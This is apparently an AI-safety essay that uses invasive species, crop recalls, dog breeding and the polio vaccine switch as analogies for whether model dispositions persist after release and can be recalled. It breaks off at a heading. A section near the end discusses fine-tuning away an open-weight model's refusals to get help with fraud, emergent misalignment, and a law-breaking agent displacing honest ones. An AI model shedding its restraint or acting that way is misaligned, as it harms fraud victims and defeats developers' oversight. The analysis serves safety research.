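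The entomologist Michener explains that Kerr planned to cross the African bees with European ones and then choose colonies with good characteristics from among the hybrids. According to a later Time report, nobody was supposed to release the bees until breeders had removed their bad temper.

*Engaging indigenous and academic knowledge on bees in the Amazon* recounts that Kerr's group had completed the first step, producing some first-generation hybrids by artificial insemination. The group kept its colonies in hives fitted with queen excluders, screens with gaps that let workers through but hold back the larger queen. In October 1957 a local beekeeper noticed the screens and removed them, and 26 queens left with small swarms. Michener says that these queens had mated in Africa, so the colonies they founded would have been purely African.

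The bees therefore escaped before anyone had selected for gentleness, so this was mainly a failure of containment. When breeders did select for gentleness, it worked fairly well. Guzmán-Novoa and Page (1999), in *Selective Breeding of Honey Bees in Africanized Areas*, reported that in a Mexican programme with more than 3,000 colonies, stinging fell by 54% over five years while honey yields rose by 16%.

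The story of the removed screens may also make the release sound more accidental than it was. Moore, Wilson and Skinner (2015), in *Africanized Bees*, point out that Kerr's own publications describe him distributing bees from his crosses to beekeepers in southern Brazil. Schneider and colleagues agree that people helped establish the population by passing queens around. If so, better screens would not have been enough to contain the bees, because people also distributed some of them deliberately.

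### How aggressive bees replaced gentle ones

The bees spread across South America at roughly 160 to 500 kilometres a year. They reached Mexico in 1986 and Texas in 1990, and colonised 17 countries within 50 years. Their range now runs from the central and southern United States to northern Argentina, according to *Reexamination of honey bee Africanization in Mexico and other regions*. Cold winters seem to be the main limit on their spread, although they don't explain why the bees were slow to settle in the warm, wet south-east of the United States.

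The European bees are more relevant than the African ones to whether dispositions persist. Kerr thought that European beekeepers had selected for gentleness for centuries. If he was right, these bees had a bred disposition, and the arrival of the African bees was a severe change in their conditions. But this history is uncertain. *Bee Updated*, a medical review, says that people have tried hard to domesticate honeybees without success, and that nobody has reported an increase in tameness.

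Whatever its origin, the gentleness did not last where the African bees thrived. Mexico's Yucatán Peninsula had one of the world's densest populations of European hives. Before the African bees came, about 95% of the bees there carried European mitochondrial DNA, which passes only from mother to offspring. Twelve years after they arrived, 87% of feral colonies carried the African kind. Beekeepers slowed the change but did not stop it, since 61% of managed colonies carried it too.

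African colonies multiply faster. Moore and colleagues report that African colonies can swarm up to 16 times a year in the tropics, compared with three to six times for feral European colonies. Small African swarms also invade European hives and replace the queen. When a European queen has mated with both kinds of male, the daughter queens with African fathers tend to emerge first and kill their rivals.

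This can change a population quickly. Suppose one colony in 1,000 is African, and African colonies double in number relative to European ones every year. After ten years, the ratio of African to European colonies has risen by a factor of 1,024, so African colonies are slightly in the majority. The surviving European colonies may all be as gentle as before, but the region has become dangerous because gentle bees left fewer descendants than African ones.

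Interbreeding changed the bees as well. Mitochondrial DNA carries no information about fathers, so it makes the European bees' disappearance look more complete than it was. Genetti and Corbett-Detig (2025), in *Signals of Ancestry-Specific Selection in Gentle Africanized Honey Bees*, used whole genomes and found that Africanized bees from Mesoamerica had 47% European ancestry on average. These bees are still aggressive, so a population can keep almost half of a gentle ancestor's genes and lose most of the gentleness.

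One likely reason is that the genes for strong defence are partly dominant, so a bee needs only one copy to show the effect. Schneider and colleagues say that first-generation hybrids may sting as much as African bees. But in an early experiment that Kempff Mercado cites, African bees left about 39 stings in the experimenter's gloves, hybrids left 1.4 and Italian bees left none. Which parent was African may explain some of the conflict, since Moore and colleagues report that hybrids with African fathers are about as defensive as African bees, while those with African mothers are less so.

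#### Deaths and attempts at control

According to Moore and colleagues, more than 1,000 people and tens of thousands of domestic animals died in stinging incidents as Africanized bees spread. The danger comes from the number of stings rather than the venom of a single bee. Given the same provocation, Africanized bees sting four to ten times as often as European bees, and a much larger share of the colony joins in. *Clinical complications in envenoming by Apis honeybee stings* still describes them as a significant risk to public health.

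Many beekeepers gave up. In the Bolivian district of Santa Cruz, only a fifth of the 5,000 hives remained about five years after the bees arrived. Kempff Mercado mentions the idea of a permanent insecticide barrier across Panama, where the land is narrowest, but clearly doubts it. He has more faith in replacing aggressive queens with gentle ones, hive by hive. The new queen's daughters gradually replace the old workers, and the colony becomes calmer within 45 to 60 days.

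A colony can easily lose this improvement if it raises its own new queen, because she mates with whatever males are flying nearby and her daughters may be aggressive again. The usual advice is therefore to replace the queen every year with a European one that mated outside the African bees' range. Beekeepers can also let queens mate locally, but then they have to keep selecting gentle colonies, destroying feral ones and maintaining enough European males that African males account for no more than a quarter of matings.

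In some places, the hybrid bees turned out to be useful. Morse, in *Killer Bees*, credits them with making Brazilian beekeeping successful, and by about 1980 Michener reported high honey yields and few stinging incidents in southern Brazil, despite large feral populations. Beekeepers there had learned to handle the bees, and interbreeding with European stock may also have made them milder.

### The gentle bees of Puerto Rico

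Africanized bees reached Puerto Rico in 1994 and were aggressive at first. By 2006, about 12 generations later, they were roughly as gentle as European bees, though nobody had run a breeding programme (Avalos, Pan and colleagues, 2017, *A soft selective sweep during rapid evolution of gentle behaviour*).

Rivera-Marchand, Oskay and Giray (2012), in *Gentle Africanized bees on an oceanic island*, measured the change by knocking on hives and waving a leather patch in front of them. The Puerto Rican bees took 57 seconds on average to deliver the first sting, compared with 58 for European bees in an earlier study. On tests of defence, Africanized and European bees had differed by 1.7 to 7.2 standard deviations in studies elsewhere, but the average difference in Puerto Rico was 0.2. The patch test covered only nine feral colonies, and the bees were gentle only in a relative sense, since both kinds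 left around 200 stings in the minute after the first sting.

Recorded harm to people also declined. Four people died in the first four years after the bees arrived, and none in the last ten years the study covered. Newspaper reports of attacks fell about a hundredfold, although people may also have learned to keep away from nests.

The Puerto Rican bees stayed small and kept their resistance to a parasitic mite, which they groom off and bite. They matter for the idea of correlated responses because they show that African hardiness and a European temper, which Kerr had wanted to combine, can go together.

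Avalos and colleagues think people were the main cause. Puerto Rico is more densely populated than any other place the bees have colonised in the Americas, so people were more likely to encounter aggressive colonies and destroy them. Genetti and Corbett-Detig add that the local government had a plan to eliminate aggressive hives quickly. The sea made it hard for new swarms to replace the ones people killed. The island also has few large predators of bee colonies, so a colony lost little by defending itself less.

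Kerr had used a similar explanation for why African bees are fierce. People in Africa burned colonies and ate the brood, and the colonies that fought hardest were the most likely to survive. In Puerto Rico, aggression instead gave people a reason to destroy a colony. When people destroy colonies, they can therefore select for opposite dispositions, depending on which colonies survive.

Another possible explanation is that the few founding colonies happened to carry many genes for gentleness. Avalos and colleagues doubt this, because early reports describe the founders as aggressive and because the genomes show signs of recent selection. They also consider whether scarce food on a tropical island favoured some other trait linked to gentleness.

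The genetic details are unsettled. Avalos and colleagues compared 30 bees each from Puerto Rico, Mexico and the United States, and found small shifts at many places in the genome, with few variants taking over completely. Genetti and Corbett-Detig reanalysed the Puerto Rican genomes with a method that traces the ancestry of each stretch of DNA. They found 14 regions where selection had favoured European ancestry, only one of which matched a region in the earlier study. Both studies suggest that selection acted on variation the bees already had.

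The case is encouraging for optimists because it shows that people can make a feral population gentler without controlling its reproduction. But it doesn't support the claim that dispositions persist, because the bees' temperament changed within 12 generations of their arrival. The change happened to be in the direction people wanted.

### Cane toads and the evolution of speed

In 1935 the Queensland sugar industry's research bureau imported about 100 cane toads from Hawaii to eat beetles whose grubs destroy cane roots. The bureau bred the toads in captivity and released their young in the cane fields, but nobody had bred them for any disposition.

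The bureau had not tested whether toads would reduce beetle numbers in Queensland. Supporters relied partly on work from Puerto Rico, where Raquel Dexter had found many pest insects in toads' stomachs. Stomach contents were a poor proxy for pest control, because toads can eat many insects without making a pest less common. The toads failed to control the Queensland beetles, whose grubs live underground and whose adults mostly feed out of the toads' reach.

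The toads then spread across northern Australia, and their behaviour changed on the way. Phillips, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *Invasion and the evolution of speed in toads*, found that the invasion front was advancing about five times as fast as in the early decades. Toads with longer legs moved faster and reached new areas first, and toads at the front had longer legs than those in long-settled areas.

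This can happen even if fast toads are no better at surviving. If toads differ in how far they travel each year, the ones at the front after a few years will be the fastest, because the others have not arrived yet. These fast toads therefore breed with each other, and their young inherit the tendency to travel far, so the next front is faster still. The same research group later raised toads from different areas under the same conditions and found that the offspring of frontline parents moved further, so the difference is at least partly inherited. Some of the large toads at the front also develop arthritis in the spine, a side effect similar to the broilers' weak legs.

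A careful test in 1935 could have revealed that toads were useless against the beetles, but it could not have measured how far the toads of 2005 would travel, because the spread itself produced faster toads. Any trial before release has this limit if the organism goes on evolving afterwards.

### Hybrid pigs on the Canadian prairies

The wild pigs of the Canadian prairies more closely resemble the bred animals in the optimists' argument. From the 1980s, farmers imported wild boar as livestock, and some crossed them with domestic pigs to get bigger animals and larger litters. Some of the pigs escaped, and when the market for boar meat collapsed around 2000, some farmers released the animals they had left.

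The crossing seems to have worked as intended, and the traits also helped the pigs outside the farm. A large body loses heat more slowly in a prairie winter, and large litters let a population recover quickly from hunting. Aschim and Brook (2019), in *Evaluating Cost-Effective Methods for Rapid and Repeatable National Scale Detection*, estimated that the pigs' range in Canada had grown by an average of 88,000 square kilometres a year over the previous decade. Farm crops and a shortage of predators presumably helped too, so it is hard to say how much of this spread came from the crossing.

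These traits persisted, which made the pigs harder to live with. The farmers had selected for size and fertility, not for staying near people or doing little damage. Whether a trait's persistence is good depends on what the breeder selected for and on what the trait does in places the breeder never considered.

### What feral animals keep and what they lose

The breeder's equation roughly predicts what should happen to a domestic trait once people stop selecting for it, because it applies whether a person or the environment determines which animals breed. Suppose the heritability of tameness is 0.3, and the animals that breed in the wild are on average half a standard deviation less tame than their generation as a whole. Tameness then falls by 0.15 standard deviations per generation. At that rate, a lead of two standard deviations that breeders had built up would disappear in about 13 generations.

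If tameness makes no difference to survival in the wild, the selection differential is zero, and average tameness stays roughly where breeders left it, apart from changes due to chance and slow mutation. Harmful domestic traits should therefore disappear first, while harmless ones may remain for a very long time and useful ones, such as the pigs' large litters, should spread.

Research on feral rabbits fits this fairly well. In *Selection against domestication alleles in introduced rabbit populations* (2024), Andrade and colleagues sequenced 297 rabbits from three continents and found that introduced populations had both wild and domestic ancestors. Gene variants that had become common during domestication tended to become rarer again in the wild. Variants with mild effects, such as a paler coat, sometimes remained fairly common, while those that would probably be a serious handicap were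 absent. Some of the most consistent signs of selection were near genes that act in the brain, so a change in behaviour is plausible, but genes alone cannot show what changed.

Feral animals don't simply turn back into their wild ancestors. On the Hawaiian island of Kauai, chickens of mixed domestic and wild ancestry live without human control. *Feralisation targets different genomic loci to domestication in the chicken* (Johnsson et al., 2016) found that natural selection there had mostly acted on different parts of the genome from those that changed during domestication. Some of the genes involved affect brooding and fertility. The birds are adapting to life on Kauai, which may leave many of the domestic changes in place.

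Brain size gives the clearest idea of how quickly domestication can reverse. Domestic mammals usually have smaller brains than their wild relatives, and feral populations usually keep the smaller brain. In *Domestication effect of reduced brain size is reverted when mink become feral*, Pohle and colleagues (2023) compared 292 skulls of American mink and found an exception. Farmed mink in Poland had smaller braincases than wild ones, but established feral mink had regained most of the lost size in about 50 generations. Mink may be unusual, because some of their close relatives shrink and regrow their skulls with the seasons.

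None of these three studies measured tameness directly. The optimists' claim that feral dogs are still friendlier than wolves remains plausible, but tameness may have done those dogs little harm. Many live on human waste, and a dog that tolerates people gets more of it. In that case, the dogs would have stayed friendly because their conditions changed less than the word "feral" suggests.

### What this predicts for a trained model

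Reassuringly, a language model can be copied exactly, unlike any of these animals. A gentle queen bee's daughters, for example, are only partly like her, whereas a copy of a model has the same parameters as the original. If somebody downloads an open-weight model and leaves it alone, its parameters will be the same in ten years. Its dispositions will not fade through neglect, though it may still behave differently in situations its training never covered.

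The animal cases suggest two ways good behaviour could become rarer anyway. One is change within the lineage, as happened in the rabbits. The AI equivalent is people fine-tuning open-weight models for their own purposes. If the parallel holds, the parts of a disposition that hinder users should disappear first. Someone who wants help with a fraud has a reason to train away a model's refusals but not its politeness. After many rounds of this fine-tuning, a model might still sound well-behaved while lacking the restraint its developer cared about most.

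The other is replacement, as in Yucatán. A well-behaved model may keep its disposition and still lose its users to a less scrupulous one. Hendrycks's law-breaking agent would spread this way, without any honest agent becoming dishonest. Tests of a single model cannot detect this, because the change is in how many people use each model.

Puerto Rico's bees suggest that outsiders can also make harmful traits less common. If the platforms that host models reliably removed the most harmful versions, people would have fewer of them to copy and build on. But swarms from elsewhere could not easily reach the island to replace the colonies people destroyed, whereas anyone with a copy of a removed model can upload it again.

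These predictions have much less support than the biology behind them. The animal studies can't tell us how fast a model's disposition would change, because a generation of animals isn't comparable to a round of training. Twelve generations of bees took 12 years, whereas a single round of narrow fine-tuning can produce emergent misalignment. However, OpenAI's experiment with extra training in good conduct suggests that developers may be able to make some dispositions harder to remove, which breeders could not do with bees.

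The toads have no established counterpart among AI models. A lineage of models could conceivably become more likely to be copied as it spreads, but none of the experiments described so far has followed models through many rounds of copying by strangers and measured their dispositions along the way. Such a study would be fairly easy to begin, since open-weight models and many of their fine-tuned descendants are public. Researchers would have to count each descendant's users as well as test its behavior, because a disposition can survive in most of the models and still be missing from the ones people use.

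## When breeders and governments tried to recall an organism

Nobody has removed the African bees from the Americas or the cane toads from Australia, but people have removed other organisms. So these two cases can't settle the optimists' third claim, that people can correct mistakes after release. Sometimes withdrawing the organism from supply was enough, but people needed a full recall when the organism could multiply without a supplier.

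### Two recalls of American maize

In 1970 southern corn leaf blight, a fungal disease, destroyed about 15% of the American maize crop, at a cost of $1 billion, according to Bruns (2017), in *Southern Corn Leaf Blight*. Most of the hybrid seed that farmers planted that year had Texas male-sterile cytoplasm. Cytoplasm is the part of a cell outside the nucleus. It carries a few genes of its own, which a maize plant inherits only from its mother, and the Texas type stops the plant from making working pollen. Seed companies make hybrid seed by crossing two lines, and the Texas type saved them from having to pull the pollen-bearing tassels off every mother plant to stop it fertilising itself.

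The Texas cytoplasm also made maize very susceptible to a new strain of the fungus. Bauer explains in *The Corn Blight Problem* that the blight had been a minor disease in the United States until 1969. A warning had come in 1961, when researchers found the new strain in the Philippines. The University of Wisconsin's *Yellow Leaf Blight of Corn* (2025) also describes an early field trial of maize lines that were genetically identical except for their cytoplasm, in which only the lines with Texas cytoplasm were susceptible to disease.

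The epidemic lasted just one year, according to *Reconsidering the Lessons Learned from the 1970 Southern Corn Leaf Blight Epidemic*, although Bruns dates it to 1970 and 1971. Seed companies went back to ordinary cytoplasm and to removing tassels, and by 1974 they were introducing other kinds of male-sterile cytoplasm that resisted the blight (Gracen and Grogan, *Diversity and Suitability for Hybrid Production*, 1974). Farmers buy new hybrid seed every year because seed saved from a hybrid crop yields less, so once the companies changed what they sold, the vulnerable plants disappeared from the fields without anyone having to retrieve them.

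#### StarLink

StarLink, another kind of maize, was much harder to get rid of, although farmers had planted far less of it. Its developer, Aventis CropScience, had genetically engineered it to make a protein that kills insects. The protein breaks down slowly in the human gut, and studies had not ruled out an allergy risk. In 1998 the US Environmental Protection Agency therefore approved StarLink for animal feed but not for human food. In September 2000 it turned up in taco shells, as *Benefits, concerns, and sustainable alternatives to genetically modified crops* recounts. Food companies recalled products, and Aventis gave up its registration, which ended the planting.

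The maize already in the food supply was a bigger problem. *Molecular farming navigates a complex regulatory landscape* reports that StarLink covered about 600,000 acres over three years, less than half a percent of the country's maize. Inspectors and companies still ran 4 million tests on 4 billion bushels, about one test per truckload. *Transgene Biocontainment Strategies for Molecular Farming* reports an estimated cost to Aventis of $500 million.

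Such a small crop caused so much trouble because grain handlers mix harvests from many farms. If one delivery in 200 contains StarLink and each silo holds 100 deliveries, about 39% of the silos will contain some. Wind also carries maize pollen to neighbouring fields, and spilled kernels can sprout the next year. In 2002 another company, ProdiGene, failed to remove plants that had grown from the previous season's engineered maize, and those plants contaminated a soybean crop.

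In both recalls, the supplier could stop selling the seed and farmers had other maize to plant. The StarLink recall had to be more complete, because even a trace of StarLink made a load of grain illegal as food, whereas a few Texas-cytoplasm plants in a field of resistant maize could do little harm. Regulators never established that StarLink endangered public health, so the high cost is evidence that the recall was difficult, not that the maize was dangerous.

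### A poisonous potato and its descendants

The Lenape potato, which American breeders released in 1967, made excellent crisps but was unusually rich in glycoalkaloids, bitter toxins that potatoes produce. The accepted safety limit is 20 milligrams per 100 grams. Sinden, Sanford and Webb, in *Genetic and Environmental Control of Potato Glycoalkaloids*, report that Lenape averaged 29 milligrams across 39 locations in the United States. At one location with stressful growing conditions, it reached 65 milligrams. Kennebec, an ordinary variety with a fairly high toxin content, reached only 16 milligrams under the same conditions.

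Lenape's toxins probably came from a wild South American potato that the breeders had used to improve yield and crisp quality. The breeders apparently brought in the harmful genes along with the useful ones. Researchers could not confirm this by testing the wild plant, because nobody had kept it. Boudry and Friederich blame a reactivated dormant gene for poisonous potatoes, but this explanation does not seem to fit Lenape.

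Two Canadians discovered the problem by accident in 1969. One of them had become ill after eating some Lenapes, according to an account quoted in CooksInfo's *Lenape Potatoes*. Some people resisted withdrawing the variety, but the US Department of Agriculture and Pennsylvania's agricultural research station withdrew it in February 1970, only about three years after its release. Growers had had little time to come to depend on it. Because potatoes are grown from pieces of potato instead of seed, anyone who kept a few Lenapes could have gone on growing exact copies, but they had little reason to.

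Breeders kept Lenape's useful genes. They crossed it with another variety to produce Atlantic, which the department released in 1978 and which growers plant widely for crisps, according to the Potato Association of America's *Atlantic (Solanum tuberosum)*. According to Lenape's record in the National Plant Germplasm System, the American gene bank still keeps the potato as a standard for high toxin levels.

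Withdrawing an organism is therefore different from withdrawing its lineage. A toxic parent's offspring need not be toxic. When researchers crossed Lenape with a variety called Houma and tested 20 of the offspring, toxin levels ranged from 3 to 37 milligrams, with some well below Houma's own 10.3. Breeders could keep those and discard the rest, because a laboratory can measure the toxin in every new variety before anyone eats it. If the harmful trait had been impossible to measure, the only safe course would have been to give up all of Lenape's descendants.

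### Restoring a gene to Dalmatians

Sometimes a whole breed has the fault, so breeders can't replace affected animals with healthy ones of the same breed. Bannasch, Safra and colleagues (2008) found in *Mutations in the SLC2A9 Gene Cause Hyperuricosuria and Hyperuricemia in the Dog* that every purebred Dalmatian had two faulty copies of a gene that helps the body process uric acid. The acid builds up in the urine and can form stones, which sometimes block the urinary tract and can kill the dog. *The challenges of pedigree dog health* explains that the fault lies close to a gene that affects spot size. The fault probably became universal because breeders selected for a distinctive pattern.

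Choosing the healthiest Dalmatians as parents could not have brought the working gene back, because under the breeder's equation selection requires heritable variation, and the breed had none at this gene. Breeders crossed a Dalmatian with a Pointer, which had two working copies, and then repeatedly crossed the descendants with Dalmatians. On average, half of each later litter inherited the working copy, and breeders used only those puppies as parents. Each further cross halves the expected share of Pointer ancestry, from 50% in the first litter to about 1.6% after five more crosses. One working copy is enough to keep uric acid low, so these almost entirely Dalmatian dogs did not have the problem. The American Kennel Club has registered dogs from this line.

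The repair worked because another breed still had the working gene. It added healthy dogs without removing affected ones, so it was not a recall, and owners of other Dalmatians could go on breeding them. The fault will disappear from the breed only if breeders choose the repaired line often enough, and some may dislike that line if the working gene tends to be inherited with the Pointer's version of the nearby spot gene.

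### Trapping the last coypu

Britain's removal of the coypu, a large water rodent from South America, is the clearest example here of people recalling an organism whose reproduction they no longer controlled. Farmers had imported it for its fur. Escaped animals, probably from three farms near Norwich, founded a feral population that damaged crops, wild plants and river banks.

A first campaign in the 1960s failed. WISEArchive's *A life with introduced animals* includes a first-hand account of the plan. Trappers started at the edge of the coypus' range and worked inwards in rings, but the animals went on breeding in the best habitat at the centre and moved back into places the trappers had cleared. The trappers caught 40,000, but the winter of 1962–63 was the coldest for 200 years, so at the time nobody could tell how much of the decline was due to trapping.

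*The Eradication of Coypus from Britain* (Baker, 2013) describes how the government studied the animals before trying again. Scientists dissected more than 30,000 carcasses and used the results to model how the population responded to trapping and cold. A trial along 30 kilometres of river showed that cage traps alone could clear an area. The new campaign began in 1981 with 24 trappers. Success would put them out of work, so the government offered a bonus of up to three years' pay if they finished within six years, and a smaller one if they took longer.

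The number of adult coypus fell from about 6,000 in 1981 to almost none by the spring of 1987, partly because of cold winters. In January 1989 the minister of agriculture declared the campaign a success but said that nobody could be certain that coypus were extinct in Britain (Hansard (1989)). That December, searchers caught one more, an old male scarred from fighting (Atkinson, in *Precision Extinction*). There have been no confirmed wild coypus since, according to ENDURE's *A success story*.

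Trapping can go on forever without eliminating a population if trappers remove too few animals each year. Suppose a population of 10,000 doubles each year before trappers remove some of the animals. If they remove half, the population stays at 10,000. If they remove three quarters, it halves each year and disappears in about 13 years. If they remove 90%, it falls to a fifth each year and disappears in about six. In general, a population that multiplies by λ each year shrinks only if people then remove more than 1 − 1/λ of it.

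Italy had the same species but did not remove it fast enough. Panzacchi, Bertolino and colleagues (2007) report in *Population control of coypu Myocastor coypus in Italy* that Italian authorities killed 220,688 coypus between 1995 and 2000 while the population went on spreading. They compare Britain's spending of €5 million over 11 years with an Italian cost of €14 million over six, but most of the Italian figure is damage. Italy spent only €2.6 million on control, or about €440,000 a year, which is close to Britain's €450,000, but only Britain was able to stop spending.

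By then, Panzacchi and colleagues considered eradication impossible in Italy because coypus were too widespread. *Eradication of Australia's vertebrate pests* (2020) defines eradication as complete and permanent removal by a fixed date. A campaign without an end date is continuing control, which is what Italy was paying for.

Starting earlier can make eradication much cheaper. A pair of Himalayan porcupines escaped from a wildlife park in Devon in 1969 and bred. A ten-year effort removed six animals, at a cost Baker puts at about €175,000. But an early start isn't always necessary, since Britain's successful coypu campaign began roughly half a century after the animals became established.

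### The withdrawal of a live polio vaccine

The oral polio vaccine contains live polioviruses. Virologists obtained its strains by growing polioviruses in the laboratory and keeping those that multiplied in the gut but rarely attacked the nerves. The strains are therefore mild partly because of artificial selection, and the withdrawal of one of them is the largest attempt yet to recall an organism that people had selected to be safe.

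A vaccinated child sheds the weakened virus and can pass it on. This is partly an advantage, because people who catch it also become immune. The vaccine is cheap, and health workers can give it as drops. Polio cases have fallen by more than 99.9% since 1988, when governments and health agencies set up the Global Polio Eradication Initiative (GPEI), and the vaccine is a major reason for the decline.

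#### How the virus became dangerous again

Once the vaccine virus is in a human gut, nobody is selecting it for mildness. The mutations that weaken it also tend to slow its growth there, so variants that lose them have an advantage, and the virus can lose them within weeks. This loss paralyses one or two children in every million after their first vaccination, according to *Population Immunity against Serotype-2 Poliomyelitis*.

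The altered virus can also spread. In a well-vaccinated community it soon runs out of people to infect, but where few people are immune it can circulate for years. It then spreads and causes paralysis as readily as wild poliovirus does. Scientists call this a circulating vaccine-derived poliovirus. One stretch of its genes changes by about 1%, or roughly ten genetic letters, a year, so a virus with 20 changes there has probably been spreading for about two years.

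The virus stayed mild only while people were choosing which viruses multiplied, so it counts against the optimists' second claim as well as their third.

#### The switch of April 2016

Poliovirus has three types, and the original vaccine contained all of them. By 2015 there was a strong case for removing type 2 from the vaccine. Doctors had found no case of wild type 2 polio since 1999, and the vaccine had become the only known source of type 2 disease. *Introduction of Inactivated Poliovirus Vaccine* (2015) counted 686 cases of paralysis from circulating vaccine-derived viruses since 2006, more than 97% of them type 2.

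In April 2016, over about two weeks, 155 countries and territories replaced the old vaccine with one that contained only types 1 and 3. They had been using about 2 billion doses a year, according to *Implementing the Synchronized Global Switch from Trivalent to Bivalent Oral Polio Vaccines*. Governments were supposed to destroy any old vaccine they had left and give every child at least one dose of inactivated vaccine, which contains killed virus. Killed virus cannot spread or regain its strength, and it protects a child against paralysis, but it does much less to stop live virus from passing through the gut to other people.

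GPEI at first considered the operation a success and published an article titled *Study shows “the switch” was a success*. For two years the outbreaks stayed within four countries. There were then 84 cases of type 2 paralysis in 7 countries in the third year, 544 cases in 21 countries in the fourth, and more than 1,000 cases in 24 countries in the fifth.

The official evaluation, Molodecky and Sutter's *Evaluation of the 2016 switch from tOPV to bOPV* (September 2024), concluded that "the switch was a failure". Type 2 outbreaks had paralysed more than 3,300 children in 43 countries, and GPEI had spent more than $1.8 billion responding to them. Between January 2010 and April 2016, there had been 318 cases in 15 countries.

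Molodecky and Sutter call this a tenfold increase, but the two periods differ in length. Annual cases rose about eightfold, from about 50 to more than 400. The comparison also leaves out children whom the old vaccine paralysed directly, without an outbreak. There were about 200 to 400 such cases a year across all three types, and GPEI's *OPV Cessation* attributes up to 38% of them to type 2. Including those type 2 cases raises the old total to at most about 200 a year, half the later number of outbreak cases. The switch still looks like a failure, though nobody knows how many outbreaks would have happened without it.

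#### Why the outbreaks continued

Molodecky and Sutter mainly blame the failure to stop outbreaks once they had begun. In the first two or three years, many children were still immune from earlier vaccination. Pakistan and Syria used that time to end their outbreaks with large vaccination campaigns. Nigeria and the Democratic Republic of the Congo did not end theirs, and the virus spread to neighbouring countries.

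The best tool for stopping the vaccine-derived virus was the same live type 2 vaccine it came from. GPEI had stockpiled this vaccine for emergencies and by 2018 had distributed 126 million doses in 11 countries, according to *Progress Toward Poliovirus Containment Implementation*. A thorough vaccination campaign could end an outbreak, but one that missed too many children could start another. By 2024, scientists had identified 26 separate type 2 vaccine-derived strains in the Democratic Republic of the Congo since the switch, 22 of which came from type 2 vaccine used within the country.

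GPEI was also short of vaccine. It had reduced its planned stockpile from 750 million doses to 519 million, and manufacturers had stopped making the raw material. Between the third and fourth years, cases rose more than sixfold, but the number of doses used stayed at about 110 million a year. In the fourth year, 42% of the viruses detected were outside the areas where health workers were vaccinating. GPEI had also gone ahead with the switch after securing only about half the inactivated vaccine it needed.

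Leftover vials were a smaller problem. Most countries checked fewer than 30% of their local health facilities for them, and forgotten vaccine may have started a 2019 outbreak in Pakistan that lasted two years and paralysed more than 500 children there and in Afghanistan. But nearly all the other new strains appeared where health workers were known to have used type 2 vaccine. Collecting every vial would have prevented only some of the harm, because much of the virus was already in people.

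Infected people are hard to find because type 2 paralyses only about one in 2,000 of them. At least three outbreaks were spreading undetected at the time of the switch, in Somalia, Syria and the Philippines. Sewage tests can find the virus before it paralyses anyone, but they work poorly in some of the places that need them most. In the Democratic Republic of the Congo, only 2.5% of more than 2,000 sewage samples contained the outbreak virus, although the country had more than 700 cases.

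Egypt shows that a country can limit the harm even when it can't quickly stop the virus. More than 95% of its children had received their routine vaccinations, including the inactivated vaccine. Type 2 virus circulated there for about two years from 2020, but no child was paralysed.

Reversing the switch was also difficult, because strict rules for containing type 2 virus had led manufacturers to stop producing it. Molodecky and Sutter say this limited GPEI's ability to bring the old vaccine back. They also criticise GPEI for not deciding in advance what would count as failure, which made it slower to change course.

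#### A more stable vaccine

Health workers began using a new type 2 vaccine, nOPV2, in March 2021 (*Impediments to Progress Toward Polio Eradication During 2014–2024*). Scientists had engineered it to make it harder for the virus to regain its strength. It was an improvement, but by May 2024 it had itself given rise to at least 15 circulating strains in ten countries, which paralysed 94 children. Some governments had also delayed their response to outbreaks while they waited for the new vaccine, which gave the older strains more time to spread.

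In September 2026 the World Health Organization reported that polio detections in its African region had fallen by 33%, with 183 recorded so far that year, and that five outbreaks had ended (Paul (2026), in *Africa moves closer to polio-free future as detections fall 33%, WHO says*). But ten years after the switch, countries are still vaccinating children to stop outbreaks of vaccine-derived virus.

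GPEI still plans to withdraw the other two types eventually. Molodecky and Sutter advise it to end the current outbreaks first, to keep making the old vaccines for more than five years afterwards, and to consider withdrawing them one region at a time. A mistake with type 1 would be worse, because it paralyses about one in 200 people it infects, ten times the rate for type 2.

### The conditions for a successful recall

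Five conditions seem to influence whether people can take an organism back. The table compares the cases on each of them.

| Case | Who controlled reproduction? | Could people identify carriers? | Was there a substitute? | Were holders willing to give it up? | When did action begin? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas-cytoplasm maize | Seed companies | Yes, from breeding records | Yes, ordinary maize | Yes, after the epidemic | After it had become dominant | Replaced within a few years |
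| StarLink maize | Seed suppliers, but pollen and spilled grain also spread it | Yes, by testing each load | Yes, other maize | Yes, once it was found in food | After three seasons | Planting ended at once; clearing the food supply took years |
| Lenape potato | Breeders and growers | Yes, by name or toxin test | Yes, other potatoes | Mostly, after some resistance | About three years after release | Withdrawn, but kept as a parent |
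| Dalmatians | Dog breeders | Yes, by gene test | Yes, a gene from Pointers | Owners kept their dogs | After the whole breed had the fault | Repaired in one line |
| Coypu in Britain | Nobody | Yes, by trapping and field signs | None needed | Nobody owned the wild animals | About 50 years after establishment, for the successful campaign | Eradicated |
| Coypu in Italy | Nobody | Yes, by trapping and field signs | None needed | Nobody owned the wild animals | Decades after establishment | Still spreading in 2000 |
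| Type 2 vaccine virus | Nobody, once a child had shed it | Only partly, because most infections are silent | Only partly | Yes, 155 countries and territories | After decades of use | Vaccine withdrawn from routine use; virus still spreading |

Of the conditions considered, control of reproduction best matches which recalls succeeded. Breeders and seed companies corrected their maize, potatoes and dogs mainly by changing what they produced next. Where nobody controlled reproduction, people had to remove the organism faster than it multiplied, and only Britain managed to. But this condition is hard to separate from the others. For example, nobody controlled the vaccine virus's reproduction, but it was also hard to detect and had no adequate substitute, so we can't tell how much each factor contributed to the failure.

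The table's five yes-or-no conditions can combine in 32 ways, but it has only seven cases, so most combinations are missing. Writers also tend to choose impressive or disastrous recalls, so the table is not a fair sample for estimating how often recalls succeed. It is more useful for ruling out simple rules. StarLink shows that a recall can be expensive even with a good test and a willing supplier. In Britain, people succeeded in recalling coypus despite starting late and not controlling their reproduction.

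The two coypu campaigns come closest to a controlled comparison, because they targeted the same species with similar annual spending. But Britain had a smaller coypu population in one region, a single organisation in charge and several cold winters, while Italy had local campaigns across a much larger area. Any of these differences could explain the different outcomes.

The cases provide the least evidence about recalling an organism from people who want to keep it. Farmers did not want to keep maize that a fungus would destroy, and governments agreed to stop using the type 2 vaccine. Withdrawing the Lenape potato met some resistance, but it had been on the market for only about three years and other potatoes could replace it. No case involved large numbers of people who refused to give up an organism that they valued highly and could copy themselves.

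## Whether a deployed AI model and its descendants can be recalled

An AI model is easy to recall if only the developer and its partners have copies. Many models are hosted, meaning they run only on computers that the developer or a partner company controls. Customers send text and get text back, but they never hold the model's parameters. If the developer stops answering requests, the model stops working for everyone, so withdrawing it also recalls it. Withdrawal and recall become separate problems when the developer publishes the parameters or somebody trains another model on the outputs.

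### Hosted models

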